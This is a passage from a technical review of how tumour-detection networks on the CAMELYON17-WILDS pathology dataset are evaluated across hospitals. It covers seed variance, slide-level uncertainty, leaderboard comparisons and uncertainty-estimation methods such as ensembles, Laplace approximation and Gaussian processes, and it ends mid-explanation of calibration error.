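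Leaving out each hospital in turn is the best way to support a claim about new hospitals in general, because it gives five test results instead of one. These results are not independent, since any two training sets share three of their four hospitals. The method also takes a lot of compute. Ten runs per test hospital add up to 50 training runs, or 200 if every other hospital also takes a turn as the validation hospital.

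The single-source design, which Koh and colleagues attribute to Tellez and colleagues (2019), is hard for a different reason. Its training data come from one hospital and contain no examples of how laboratories differ, so methods that compare hospitals during training can't be used.

Because a split by scanner also changes the laboratory, a slightly better design trains a network on only the two Nijmegen hospitals and tests it on the other three. All three have a new laboratory, but Arnhem uses the same type of scanner as the training hospitals, while Utrecht and LabPON do not. Comparing one hospital with two still gives only weak evidence about the effect of scanners.

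Pooling is the riskiest of these designs. Merging Arnhem with Utrecht gives 119,958 patches, 71% of them from Utrecht. The 2021 baseline would score about 74.6% on the merged set, although it scores 84.9% on Arnhem and 70.3% on Utrecht. Pooling can also hide calibration errors completely. Suppose a network has a confidence of 0.8 on every patch, and is correct on 90% of patches at one hospital and 70% at another. With equal numbers of patches, the pooled accuracy is 80% and the network looks perfectly calibrated, although it is underconfident at the first hospital and overconfident at the second. Studies should report results separately for each hospital, even if they also report an average.

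### Seeds and validation hospitals

A seed is the number that starts a program's random-number generator. It determines a network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the training patches. Koh and colleagues trained their baseline with ten seeds and otherwise identical settings, and its accuracy at Utrecht had a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. If the spread is roughly bell-shaped, about one run in twenty will score below 58% or above 83%.

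With this much spread, comparing methods on only a few seeds is nearly useless. If two methods are equally good and both vary this much, the difference between their mean accuracies has a standard error of 5.2 points with three seeds each and 2.9 points with ten. Reporting only the best of ten seeds raises the reported accuracy by nearly ten points on average, because the highest of ten random draws lies about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

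The usual remedy of training many networks and keeping the one with the best validation accuracy doesn't work here. Koh and colleagues plotted each seed's accuracy at Arnhem against its accuracy at Utrecht, and the Utrecht values varied far more. This is partly because they used early stopping, keeping each network as it was when its accuracy at Arnhem peaked. Some networks do well at both the training hospitals and Utrecht, but in their words "we cannot reliably choose these models from just the training/validation set".

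The choice of validation hospital also matters. The baseline was tuned once on held-out patches from the training hospitals and once on Arnhem. The table gives mean accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation across runs in brackets.

| Tuned on | Accuracy at training hospitals | Accuracy at Utrecht |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospitals | 98.7 (0.1) | 65.8 (4.9) |
| Arnhem | 93.2 (5.2) | 70.3 (6.4) |

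Tuning on Arnhem raised accuracy by 4.5 points at Utrecht and lowered it by 5.5 at the training hospitals. The gain has a standard error of about 2.5 points, so it is suggestive but not conclusive. The first row is more worrying. The ten networks look interchangeable at the training hospitals, where their accuracy averaged 98.7% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, but at Utrecht the standard deviation was nearly 5 points.

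Tuning on an unfamiliar domain isn't always better. Koh and colleagues cite Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who found it worse on DomainBed, a collection of benchmarks with fewer and more dissimilar domains, such as photos and cartoons. Tuning on Arnhem also uses labels from a fourth hospital, so someone with labels from only three can't reproduce the resulting network.

### Does accuracy at the training hospitals predict accuracy elsewhere?

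Choosing a model would be easy if the most accurate network at the training hospitals were also the most accurate at a new one. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that this kind of rule holds on many image datasets. They trained a wide range of models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on familiar data. They first applied a probit transform, $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The points then lay close to a straight line,

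$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on familiar data}) + b .$$

The usual measure of fit is $R^2$, the share of the variation that the line explains. It was 0.98 for satellite images from later years and above 0.99 for re-collected versions of two standard photo datasets. With a slope $a$ of 0.6 and $b=0$, for example, a model with 95% accuracy on familiar data has 84% on new data, and one with 99% has 92%. On datasets with such a high $R^2$, improving accuracy on familiar data reliably improves accuracy on new data.

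Miller and colleagues also give a simple mathematical setting that produces such a line. Two classes form round Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, with centres at $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and width $\sigma$. The shift changes $\mu$ to $\alpha\mu + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a random direction, and $\sigma$ to $\gamma\sigma$. When $d$ is large, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction a linear classifier uses, so $\Delta$ barely affects the classifier. The slope is then $\alpha/\gamma$ for every such classifier, and departures from the line shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. The argument fails if the shift lies along directions that the classifiers use or changes the shape of the clouds. A change of stain could well lie along such directions, because it shifts images along a few colour directions that different networks use to different degrees.

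CAMELYON17-WILDS is one of their exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals had anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% at Utrecht. Miller and colleagues tried several ways of restoring the line:

| Training | $R^2$, single runs | $R^2$, averages over ten seeds |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, to convergence | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Early stopping on Arnhem | – | 0.46 |
| Early stopping on the training hospitals | – | 0.77 |
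| Pretraining on ImageNet (everyday photos) | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| Random colour changes during training | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Averaging over seeds made no difference to ordinary training, so seed variation can't be the whole explanation. Colour changes helped most and also raised accuracy at Utrecht, which fits the evidence that stain causes much of the loss. But all the models trained this way were accurate at the training hospitals, so the $R^2$ of 0.95 describes the fit only over a narrow range of accuracies. A high $R^2$ also doesn't imply high accuracy. Early stopping on the training hospitals made accuracy at Utrecht more predictable here, but tuning on those hospitals gave lower accuracy at Utrecht in the WILDS baselines.

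Another possible cause is the small number of test slides. To check whether this could matter, Miller and colleagues built artificial test sets of 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cats by repeatedly distorting a smaller set of originals. The fit was poor with only one or two originals per class and much better with hundreds ($R^2$ rose from 0.66 to 0.94). Doing the same to the training set harmed the fit much less, with $R^2$ still at 0.89 for two originals per class.

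Overlap between the training patches and the in-distribution test patches may add to the problem. In a dataset of wildlife photos, an older split put pictures from the same burst in both the training and test sets. The fine-tuned models then all had high accuracy on familiar cameras, but their accuracy on new cameras varied widely. The in-distribution validation set of CAMELYON17-WILDS has a similar flaw, since its patches come from the training slides.

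In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) retrained only the last layer of the ten DenseNet-121 networks that Koh and colleagues had trained, with ten new seeds for one to ten epochs (passes through the training data). Within nearly every network, changing the number of epochs moved in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy in opposite directions.

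Those movements were small, so they also trained last layers in groups of 24, with a penalty whenever two layers in a group were sensitive to the same features. The resulting classifiers covered a much wider range. In the clearest cases, accuracy at the new hospital first rose along with accuracy at the training hospitals, then fell while training-hospital accuracy was still rising.

Such a peak is possible when a feature separates the classes at the training hospitals but indicates the wrong class elsewhere. For instance, nuclei of a certain darkness might mark tumour at three hospitals and normal tissue at a fourth that stains more heavily. A network that relies more on this feature improves at the first three and gets worse at the fourth. Earlier studies could easily miss the effect. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks into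 one plot, the downward slopes disappeared. The points instead formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy at the training hospitals and very different accuracy at the new one.

These results don't establish a general rule about hospitals, because the classifiers differed only in their last layer, the pattern was hard to see for some networks, and, as Teney and colleagues point out, the best leaderboard entries beat all of their classifiers on both measures. The effect also depends on the dataset. Miller and colleagues tested networks after every epoch on a standard photo dataset and found that they stayed on the same rising line as other models. On CAMELYON17-WILDS, however, choosing the epoch with the highest accuracy at the training hospitals may select a later epoch than the best one for a new hospital.

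Ten seeds are therefore a minimum, and Koh and colleagues require ten for leaderboard entries on this dataset, compared with three on most others. A paper should give the mean, the standard deviation and preferably each run's result, with separate figures for the training hospitals, for Arnhem and for Utrecht. It should also say which hospital's data were used to decide when to stop training and which settings to choose. Nobody should look at the Utrecht labels until those decisions are final.

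### How much ten slides can show

Extra seeds reduce the noise from training, but every network is tested on the same ten Utrecht slides. With 85,054 patches, the textbook standard error of an 80% accuracy is $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/85{,}054}$, or 0.14 percentage points. That formula assumes independent patches, but patches from one slide share a patient, a stain and often a single tumour, so a network that misclassifies one is more likely to misclassify the others.

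Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the variance. For slides with $m$ patches each and a correlation $\rho$ between the correctness of two patches from the same slide,

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho, \qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} .$$

Here $m$ averages 8,505. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the design effect is about 426 and the effective sample is about 200 patches. The standard error is then $\sqrt{0.8\times0.2/200}$, or 2.8 points, which is twenty times the textbook figure. A 95% interval around 80% runs from roughly 74% to 86%.

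The value 0.05 is an assumption, but it is easy to interpret. It corresponds to slides whose accuracies differ with a standard deviation of about 9 points, and an evaluator can check this by computing accuracy slide by slide. Other values give the following, again for an accuracy of 80%:

| Standard deviation between slides | $\rho$ | Effective patches | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.01 | 990 | 1.3 points |
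| 9 points | 0.05 | 200 | 2.8 points |
| 18 points | 0.20 | 50 | 5.7 points |

When each slide supplies thousands of patches, the effective sample size is close to the number of slides divided by $\rho$. Taking more patches from the same ten slides adds almost nothing to it, while doubling the number of slides doubles it. The effective sample is smaller when some slides supply more patches than others. If three slides supplied 20% of the patches each and the other seven shared the rest equally, the ten slides would be equivalent to only seven that contributed equally, and the standard error at $\rho=0.05$ would rise to 3.4 points.

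An evaluator can get an interval by resampling whole slides. The evaluator draws ten slides at random with replacement, computes the accuracy on all their patches, repeats this a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the results. WILDS records the slide of every patch, so this needs no extra data. To compare two methods, the evaluator should compute the difference in accuracy on each draw, because a difficult slide usually lowers the accuracy of both. The same procedure works for calibration measures.

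With only ten slides, these intervals tend to be somewhat too narrow. A few slides supply most of the tumour, so some draws contain very little of it, and it is worth resampling the accuracy on tumour and on normal patches separately. Siddique and colleagues got their very wide interval for Arnhem from the same kind of resampling, but by patient.

### From one hospital to hospitals in general

Resampling Utrecht's slides shows how the result might change with other slides from the same hospital, but even a perfect interval for Utrecht would not show how results vary between hospitals. That variation cannot be estimated from one test hospital. Koh and colleagues draw the same lesson from the gap between Arnhem and Utrecht, and warn developers against overfitting to the single test hospital.

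Leaving out each hospital in turn is better, but it still gives only five results. Suppose the five accuracies have a standard deviation of 8 points. If the hospitals are a random sample and their accuracies are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval for a sixth hospital is the mean plus or minus $2.78 \times 8 \times \sqrt{1+1/5}$, or about 24 points. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because all five hospitals are Dutch, two are in the same city, and one team scanned the slides of three of them. A good result on all five is weak evidence that a model will work at a hospital in another country with a different scanner.

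### Leaderboard tracks and faulty comparisons

The WILDS leaderboard has two tracks for this dataset. Koh and colleagues require entrants on the first track to train from scratch, without colour-specific methods such as colour augmentation. Entrants on the second track may use those methods and pretrained networks.

The first track suits a researcher who wants to know whether a general method helps with domain shift. The second is closer to what a pathology department would use. The 97.3% that Zheng and colleagues got with Phikon belongs in the second track, and we can learn little about the classifier on top by comparing that result with the 70.3% baseline. The distinction also matters for uncertainty estimates, because a method that flags errors well on a network with 70% accuracy may be much less useful on one trained with colour augmentation, which makes fewer and possibly different errors.

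Patch counts are a quick check on whether a paper used the split it names. In *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) propose a training method meant to keep confidence reliable under shift. They state that they follow the official WILDS splits, and their 302,436 training patches match. But they list 69,137 validation patches and 78,301 test patches, and no combination of the official sets gives either number. The two official validation sets total 68,464 patches, and the official test set has 85,054. The paper also lists 323,847 wildlife photos in WILDS, compared with the official 203,029, so it may have used a different release of the data.

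The paper's validation set is also ambiguous. One table labels it "ID", but the official release has two validation sets, one from the training hospitals and one from Arnhem. Zhang and colleagues also use validation data to fit a standard correction to the confidences. If that data includes patches from Arnhem, the correction was fitted using labels from a hospital outside the training set.

Other details also limit comparison. The networks start from ImageNet weights, which puts them on the second track, and ordinary training reaches 86.8% on the test set, far above the 2021 baseline. The results are averages over three seeds. The paper reports the new method's calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) as 2.36% in the main comparison and 1.14% in a later one. These two figures differ by more than the method's lead over Mixup, a simple technique that trains on blends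 of images and scores 2.62% in the main comparison. These details don't show that the method fails, but its results are not directly comparable with those from the official split.

Some uncertainty methods change how the classifier trains, and therefore which patches it gets wrong. Such a method could make the classifier worse but still score well at detecting errors, because the errors it adds are easy to detect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes this problem. Its benchmark, which includes CAMELYON17-WILDS, keeps the architecture and training procedure the same across methods as far as possible, and uses a score that reflects both the classifier's errors and the ranking of its confidences. Error-detection results are hard to interpret without the classifier's accuracy.

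## Methods that produce an uncertainty estimate

Most methods for estimating uncertainty are meant to improve on a classifier's output probability by making several predictions for the same patch and measuring how much they differ. They rely on the assumption that predictions differ more when a patch is unlike the training data.

### Softmax confidence

A tumour classifier such as DenseNet-121 ends in two numbers, $a_T$ for tumour and $a_N$ for normal. The softmax function turns them into a tumour probability:

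$$p = \frac{e^{a_T}}{e^{a_T}+e^{a_N}} = \sigma(z), \qquad z = a_T - a_N, \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

The difference $z$ is the patch's score. A score of 0 gives a probability $p$ of 0.5, a score of 2 gives 0.88, and a score of −2 gives 0.12. Confidence is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$.

This confidence estimate takes a single pass through the network, but it doesn't measure how closely the patch resembles the training data. The score is a weighted sum of the network's features, so if a darker stain doubles the value of one feature, that feature's contribution to the score also doubles, and confidence can rise just because the stain is darker.

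### Averaging over many networks

Many different settings of a network's weights fit the training patches about equally well, and they may give different answers on a new patch. Bayesian methods treat the weights $\theta$ as unknown. They give each setting a probability $p(\theta \mid D)$ according to how well it fits the training data $D$ and how plausible it was beforehand, and then average the predictions:

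$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta \;\approx\; \bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m .$$

The integral is the Bayesian model average. DenseNet-121 has about seven million weights, which makes the integral impossible to compute exactly, so practical methods instead average over $M$ settings of the weights, called members. $p_m$ is the tumour probability from member $m$.

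The members also let us split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, such as a patch at the edge of a tumour that two pathologists would label differently. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little evidence, and more training data could reduce it. *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification* (Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual formulas, which use the entropy $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$. Entropy is 1 bit at $p=0.5$ and 0 when $p$ is 0 or 1.

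$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{noise in the data}} + \underbrace{H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{disagreement}}$$

The last term is the mutual information between the label and the choice of member. Three invented patches show how the parts behave with five members:

| Patch | Members' tumour probabilities | Mean | Total (bits) | Noise (bits) | Disagreement (bits) | Variance |
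|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.128 |
| C | 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.020 |

Confidence and total entropy both depend only on how far the mean is from 0.5, so in a two-class task such as tumour detection they always rank patches in the same order, and comparing their rankings is redundant. Here A and B are equally uncertain by both measures, and C is less uncertain. Variance between members can give a different order, and by that measure A is the most certain of the three.

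Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022), in *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*, trained five ResNet-18 networks on CAMELYON16 and tested them on its Dutch test slides and on 114 slides from a Swedish hospital. They measured how often a misclassified patch got a higher uncertainty than a correct one. Entropy and a measure based on the mean should give identical results when computed from the same averages, and on the Dutch slides they did. On the Swedish slides, however, the same ensemble scored 0.766 with entropy and 0.791 with the mean, so some of the Swedish figures probably come from different predictions or contain a mistake. This makes the paper's finding that only the mean-based measure remains reliable at a new hospital less certain.

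### Four ways to get many predictions

A deep ensemble is the simplest method. The developer trains the same architecture several times with different seeds, runs each patch through all the networks and averages the probabilities. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one. For CAMELYON17-WILDS, the developer can skip the training because Koh and colleagues released their trained networks. Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021) built their ensemble from these networks in *Laplace Redux*.

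Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout sets a random share of a layer's values to zero at each training step, which discourages the network from depending on any single value. Monte Carlo dropout leaves this on after training, when software normally switches it off, so each pass gives a slightly different prediction. In *Benchmarking Common Uncertainty Estimation Methods with Histopathological Images under Domain Shift* (2023), Mehrtens, Kurz and colleagues dropped 30% of the values after every block of a ResNet-34 and made 10 passes per patch. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues dropped 50% in one layer just before the output and made 50 passes.

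With dropout only at the end, every pass uses the same features, so software can compute them once and repeat only the last step. Making 50 predictions then takes little more computation than making one. In the tests by Pocevičiūtė and colleagues, however, this version was worse at flagging errors than the plain confidence of one network. The dropout rate affects how much the predictions differ, but the choice of rate is somewhat arbitrary. *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures for deep learning* (2026), a study of radiotherapy outcomes, tried five rates and kept the one with the best AUROC on validation data. This selects for good ranking but doesn't ensure that the predictions differ by the right amount.

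Test-time augmentation classifies altered copies of a patch (rotated, flipped, slightly recoloured) and averages the predictions. It doesn't change the network, so it works even on a commercial product that can't be modified. However, developers usually apply the same alterations as in training, so the method mostly measures sensitivity to changes that the network has already learned to ignore. It would be of little use for a stain outside that range.

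Stochastic variational inference learns a distribution over the weights during training. Each weight gets a mean and a standard deviation in place of a single value, and together these define a distribution $q(\theta)$. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim q}\left[\log p(D\mid\theta)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left[q(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\right] .$$

The first term rewards weights that fit the training labels. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from the distribution $p(\theta)$ assumed before training. At test time the software draws a set of weights from $q$, classifies the patch, and repeats. The method needs about twice the memory of an ordinary network. Seligmann and colleagues found that it took 5.7 times as long to train on satellite images, and 1.6 to 3.7 times as long on other datasets when they applied it to the last layer alone. The usual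 version treats the weights as independent, although in a trained network a change in one weight can often make up for a change in another.

### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation builds a similar distribution after training is over, in three steps.

1. Train the network in the ordinary way, which gives weights $\hat\theta$ at a low point of the loss $\mathcal{L}$.
2. Measure how sharply the loss curves upwards around that point. The curvatures in all directions form a matrix, the Hessian.
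3. Approximate the distribution of plausible weights by a bell curve centred on $\hat\theta$, with the inverse of the Hessian as its covariance:

$$p(\theta\mid D) \approx \mathcal{N}(\hat\theta, \Sigma), \qquad \Sigma = \left(\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}\big|_{\hat\theta}\right)^{-1} .$$

The Laplace approximation fits a bell curve centred on the network's trained weights and uses the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, to set its width. If the loss hardly changes when a weight moves, the training data contain little information about that weight, and the curve is wide in that direction. The Hessian for all seven million weights would have about 50 trillion entries, so the default that Daxberger and colleagues recommend covers only the last layer. It keeps the rest of the network fixed and needs one extra pass through the training data.

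With a single score, the last-layer version has a simple form. If a patch has features $\phi$, its score follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$, the ordinary score, and variance $s^2 = \phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi$. The variance is large when the features point in a direction that was rare in training. A standard approximation to the averaged probability is

$$\bar p \approx \sigma\left(\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{1+\pi s^2/8}}\right) .$$

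A score of 3 with no variance gives a probability of 0.95, and the same score with a variance of 4 gives 0.87. More variance moves the probability towards 0.5 but never past it. The method can therefore lower the confidence of a prediction that misses a tumour, but it can't change that prediction to "tumour". Daxberger and colleagues report better calibration than the plain network on CAMELYON17-WILDS, and the improvement comes entirely from the changed confidences.

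### Gaussian processes on frozen features

A Gaussian process works with similarities between patches and has no network weights of its own. Zheng and colleagues, whose version reached 97.3% accuracy at Utrecht, reduced each patch's Phikon features to 512 numbers $x$ and measured the similarity of two patches by

$$k(x,x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right) .$$

Identical patches have a similarity of 1, and very different ones have a similarity near 0. Before it uses any labels, the model assumes that each patch has an unknown score $f$, centred on 0, and that similar patches have similar scores. The labels then make some sets of scores much more plausible than others.

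A table of similarities between all 302,436 training patches would take about 730 GB, but most of it is redundant because two patches that both closely resemble a third must also resemble each other. Zheng and colleagues used accelerated randomly pivoted Cholesky, which picks a training patch at random as a pivot, works out how much of the table follows from similarity to that pivot, and subtracts that part. It then picks further pivots, favouring patches that the earlier ones approximate poorly. With 200 pivots, the full table $K$ is approximately $LL^\top$, where $L$ has one row per patch and only 200 columns, and takes about 0.5 GB. This step ran in 16 seconds on PCam.

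The formula $f = L\nu$ now gives the scores of all the training patches, where $\nu$ is a list of only 200 numbers. Many such lists are compatible with the labels, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo collects a representative sample of them. It treats the lists as positions in a landscape where more likely lists lie lower. The program places an imaginary ball at the current list, gives it a random push and follows its path for 25 short steps. It accepts the new position with a probability that corrects for errors in the simulated path, then pushes again. The ball can travel a long way while staying in likely regions, whereas random jumps would mostly land on unlikely lists. The program discards the first 1,000 positions and keeps the next 1,000.

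To classify a new patch, it uses only the 200 pivots. Each saved list gives the scores at the pivots, $u$. If $k_*$ holds the similarities of the new patch to the pivots and $K_P$ the similarities among the pivots, the new score has

$$\text{mean} = k_*^\top K_P^{-1} u, \qquad \text{variance} = 1 - k_*^\top K_P^{-1} k_* .$$

The program draws a score from this bell curve, converts it to a probability and averages over the 1,000 lists.

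If a single pivot has a score of 3, a new patch with a similarity of 0.9 to it has a mean score of 2.7 and a variance of 0.19, which gives a tumour probability of about 0.93. With a similarity of 0.1, the mean is 0.3, the variance is 0.99 and the probability is about 0.56. A patch unlike anything in training therefore gets a probability near 0.5, which plain softmax does not guarantee.

Zheng and colleagues set $\ell$ to the median distance between training patches, so two patches that far apart still have a similarity of $e^{-1/2}$, or about 0.61. A change of stain that moves a patch by a small fraction of that distance will barely raise its variance. Phikon also stays fixed, so all 1,000 lists use the same features, and their spread doesn't include uncertainty about the features themselves.

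### Credal ensembles

A credal ensemble gives a range of probabilities instead of an average. With two classes, the range runs from the lowest tumour probability among the members to the highest. If three members give 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, the range is 0.55 to 0.90. The method measures epistemic uncertainty as the highest entropy in the range minus the lowest, which here is $0.99 - 0.47 = 0.52$ bits.

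A user still needs a single probability to make a decision. Wang and colleagues choose the point that lies the same fraction of the way up each class's interval, setting that fraction so that the probabilities add up to 1. With two classes, this is always the midpoint, which is sensitive to a single outlying ensemble member. If four members give 0.90 and one gives 0.02, the average is 0.72 but the midpoint is 0.46, so the predicted class changes.

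An interval built from an ordinary ensemble reflects only the disagreement between members trained with different random seeds. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* argues that this disagreement mostly reflects chance in training. Its method, CreDRO, makes the members differ in how much they focus on hard patches. In each batch, member $i$ learns only from the fraction $\delta_i$ of patches with the highest loss. With five members, $\delta$ runs from 0.5 to 1 in equal steps, so one member learns from the harder half of each batch and another learns from all of it. CreDRO beat a standard ensemble in a rejection test on CAMELYON17. On a dataset of everyday photos, it took about 5% longer to train than a standard ensemble.

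The extra disagreement may or may not reflect differences between hospitals, depending on which patches are hard. Mehrtens and colleagues found that the lowest-confidence patches often lay at the edges of outlined tumours. If such patches also make up most of the high-loss half, the predictions of CreDRO's members will differ mainly at tumour edges, and less on patches with an unfamiliar stain.

Wang and colleagues also train a single network to output the midpoint and width of the ensemble's interval, which removes most of the computation needed for prediction. But the network learns those widths on familiar images, so its intervals may not widen at a new hospital when the ensemble's would.

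### What the methods cost

| Method | Extra training | Work per patch |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | None | 1 pass |
| Monte Carlo dropout | None if the network already has dropout | 10 to 50 passes, or about 1 with dropout only at the end |
| Deep ensemble | 5 to 10 networks in place of one | 5 to 10 passes |
| Test-time augmentation | None | 10 to 50 passes |
| Stochastic variational inference | 3 to 6 times as long, less for the last layer only | 10 passes |
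| Laplace, last layer | One pass through the training data | About 1 pass |
| Gaussian process on Phikon | About 22 minutes on one large graphics processor, plus computing the features | 1 pass through Phikon and 200 comparisons |
| Credal ensemble | As for a deep ensemble | As for a deep ensemble |

The last column matters most in a clinic. Combining methods multiplies the number of passes, so an ensemble of five networks with ten dropout passes each needs 50 passes per patch. A scan of 100,000 by 200,000 pixels, shrunk and cut up as in WILDS, has about 1.2 million patch positions before the software removes blank glass, and running 50 passes on each would take about 61 million passes.

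### Do models disagree on unfamiliar patches?

Suppose a tumour patch would get a score of $z$ from an average member if its stain were familiar. At the new hospital, member $m$ gives it

$$z_m = z - b + e_m .$$

Here $b$ is an offset that the stain causes in every member, and $e_m$ is a deviation specific to member $m$. Averaging $M$ members divides the typical size of the deviation by $\sqrt{M}$ if the deviations are independent, but it leaves $b$ unchanged. The variance between the members' scores is the variance of $e_m$ alone, so disagreement contains no information about $b$.

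With $z=2$, $b=4$ and five members, the result looks like this:

| $e_m$ | Score, familiar stain | Tumour probability | Score, new stain | Tumour probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.4 | 0.80 | −2.6 | 0.07 |
| −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.85 | −2.3 | 0.09 |
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.91 | −1.7 | 0.15 |
| 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.93 | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 0.87 | −2.0 | 0.13 |

The ensemble's prediction changes from tumour to normal, but its confidence is 0.87 in both cases. Entropy, variance, mutual information and the width of the credal interval are also unchanged. The numbers were chosen to make the two columns mirror images. With a smaller offset, the scores would be nearer 0 and confidence would fall, but it would fall because the average probability is near 0.5, and a single network's confidence would fall for the same reason.

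The hope is justified when the stain affects members differently. If each member has its own offset $b_m$ instead of the shared $b$, the variance between scores becomes $\mathrm{Var}(b_m) + \mathrm{Var}(e_m)$, assuming the two are unrelated. The offsets differ when members rely on different features. For example, a darker stain shifts the scores of a network that relies on how dark the nuclei are, but not those of a network that relies on their size. Training with different seeds encourages members to use different features only by chance, while Teney and colleagues encourage it directly by penalizing shared features.

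Methods that keep the features fixed are the most vulnerable to stain differences between hospitals. Dropout before the output, last-layer Laplace and a Gaussian process on Phikon all start from one set of features, which the stain has already shifted. Last-layer Laplace and the Gaussian process are partly protected because their variance grows as the features move away from those seen in training. This does not help if the stain shifts a tumour patch's features to where those of normal patches lay in training.

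On real slides, the WILDS baseline networks tuned on the training hospitals had nearly equal accuracy at those hospitals, but their accuracy at Utrecht varied between seeds. Their mean accuracy was 33 points lower at Utrecht, which suggests that a large part of their response to the shift is shared. Batch normalisation could cause both the variation and the shared drop, because a new stain creates a similar mismatch with the stored averages in every member, and each member's later layers then respond to it differently. That would explain why Seligmann and colleagues saw both effects disappear when they used batch statistics instead.

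The variational Gaussian process that Zheng and colleagues used for comparison is a clearer case of a shared offset. It ranked Utrecht's patches almost perfectly but missed 30% of the tumour patches. That percentage had a standard deviation of only 4 points across five seeds, so averaging the runs would probably have changed little. Zheng and colleagues suggest that variational methods underestimate how much the scores could vary. This may explain some of the overconfidence, but it is unlikely to explain the missed tumours. Extra spread around a negative score moves the probability towards 0.5 without crossing it, so the scores themselves must have been too low. The new hospital may not be the only cause, since the same method missed 18% of the tumour patches in PCam.

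Pocevičiūtė and colleagues concluded that the variation between predictions was not very different on the Swedish and Dutch slides, and called the weaker results on the Swedish slides "discouraging". This was a mild test, since the AUROC of a single network fell only from 0.975 to 0.968. A harder comparison used lobular carcinoma, a less common type of breast cancer that is harder to spot. With the same normal patches in both sets, the chance that the ensemble gave a misclassified patch a higher uncertainty than a correctly classified one was 0.84 for the common ductal type and 0.68 for lobular. Networks trained on the same slides can all fail on the same type of tumour, as they can on the same stain.

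### How to detect a shared offset

Adding members to the ensemble won't reveal the offset, so detecting it requires outside evidence, most directly labels from the new hospital. If the AUROC is high but nearly all the errors at the usual cut-off are missed tumours, the scores have moved down together. Another check is to count the patches that every member gets wrong. If ten networks each had 66% accuracy and made independent errors, about two of Utrecht's 85,054 patches would be misclassified by all ten. A count in the thousands would show that the errors are largely shared, though some of those patches may be mislabelled or hard at any hospital.

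The share of patches that a model calls tumour can be calculated without labels. On the Utrecht patches, half of which are tumour, the error rates that Zheng and colleagues report imply that the sampled Gaussian process called 50% tumour, the variational one 35% and the small neural network 31%. This check is much weaker in routine work, because nobody knows the true share in advance and a low figure may just mean that the patients are healthier.

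A laboratory can also measure part of the offset by scanning the same glass slides on the old scanner and the new one. The tissue is identical, so the average change in score is the scanner's contribution to $b$. Recolouring labelled patches from the training hospitals to match the new stain measures the stain's contribution in the same way. Both comparisons should use scores instead of probabilities, because a large offset is easy to overlook in the probabilities for normal tissue. A fall in score from −5 to −8 only lowers the tumour probability from 0.7% to 0.03%, but the same fall lowers it from 88% to 27% for a tumour patch with a score of 2.

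## Measuring calibration at an unseen hospital

With labelled patches from a new hospital, an evaluator can compare the network's predicted probabilities with how often tumour occurs. Several measures reduce that comparison to one number, and they can lead to very different conclusions about the same network.

### Four measures on ten patches

Suppose a network gives ten patches from a new hospital the following tumour probabilities.

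| Tumour probability | Tumour patches | Normal patches | Network's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 0 | Tumour | 2 of 2 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 | Tumour | 1 of 1 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | Normal | 1 of 2 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 4 | Normal | 4 of 5 |

The network is right on eight patches, and both of its errors are missed tumours.

The expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $n$ patches,

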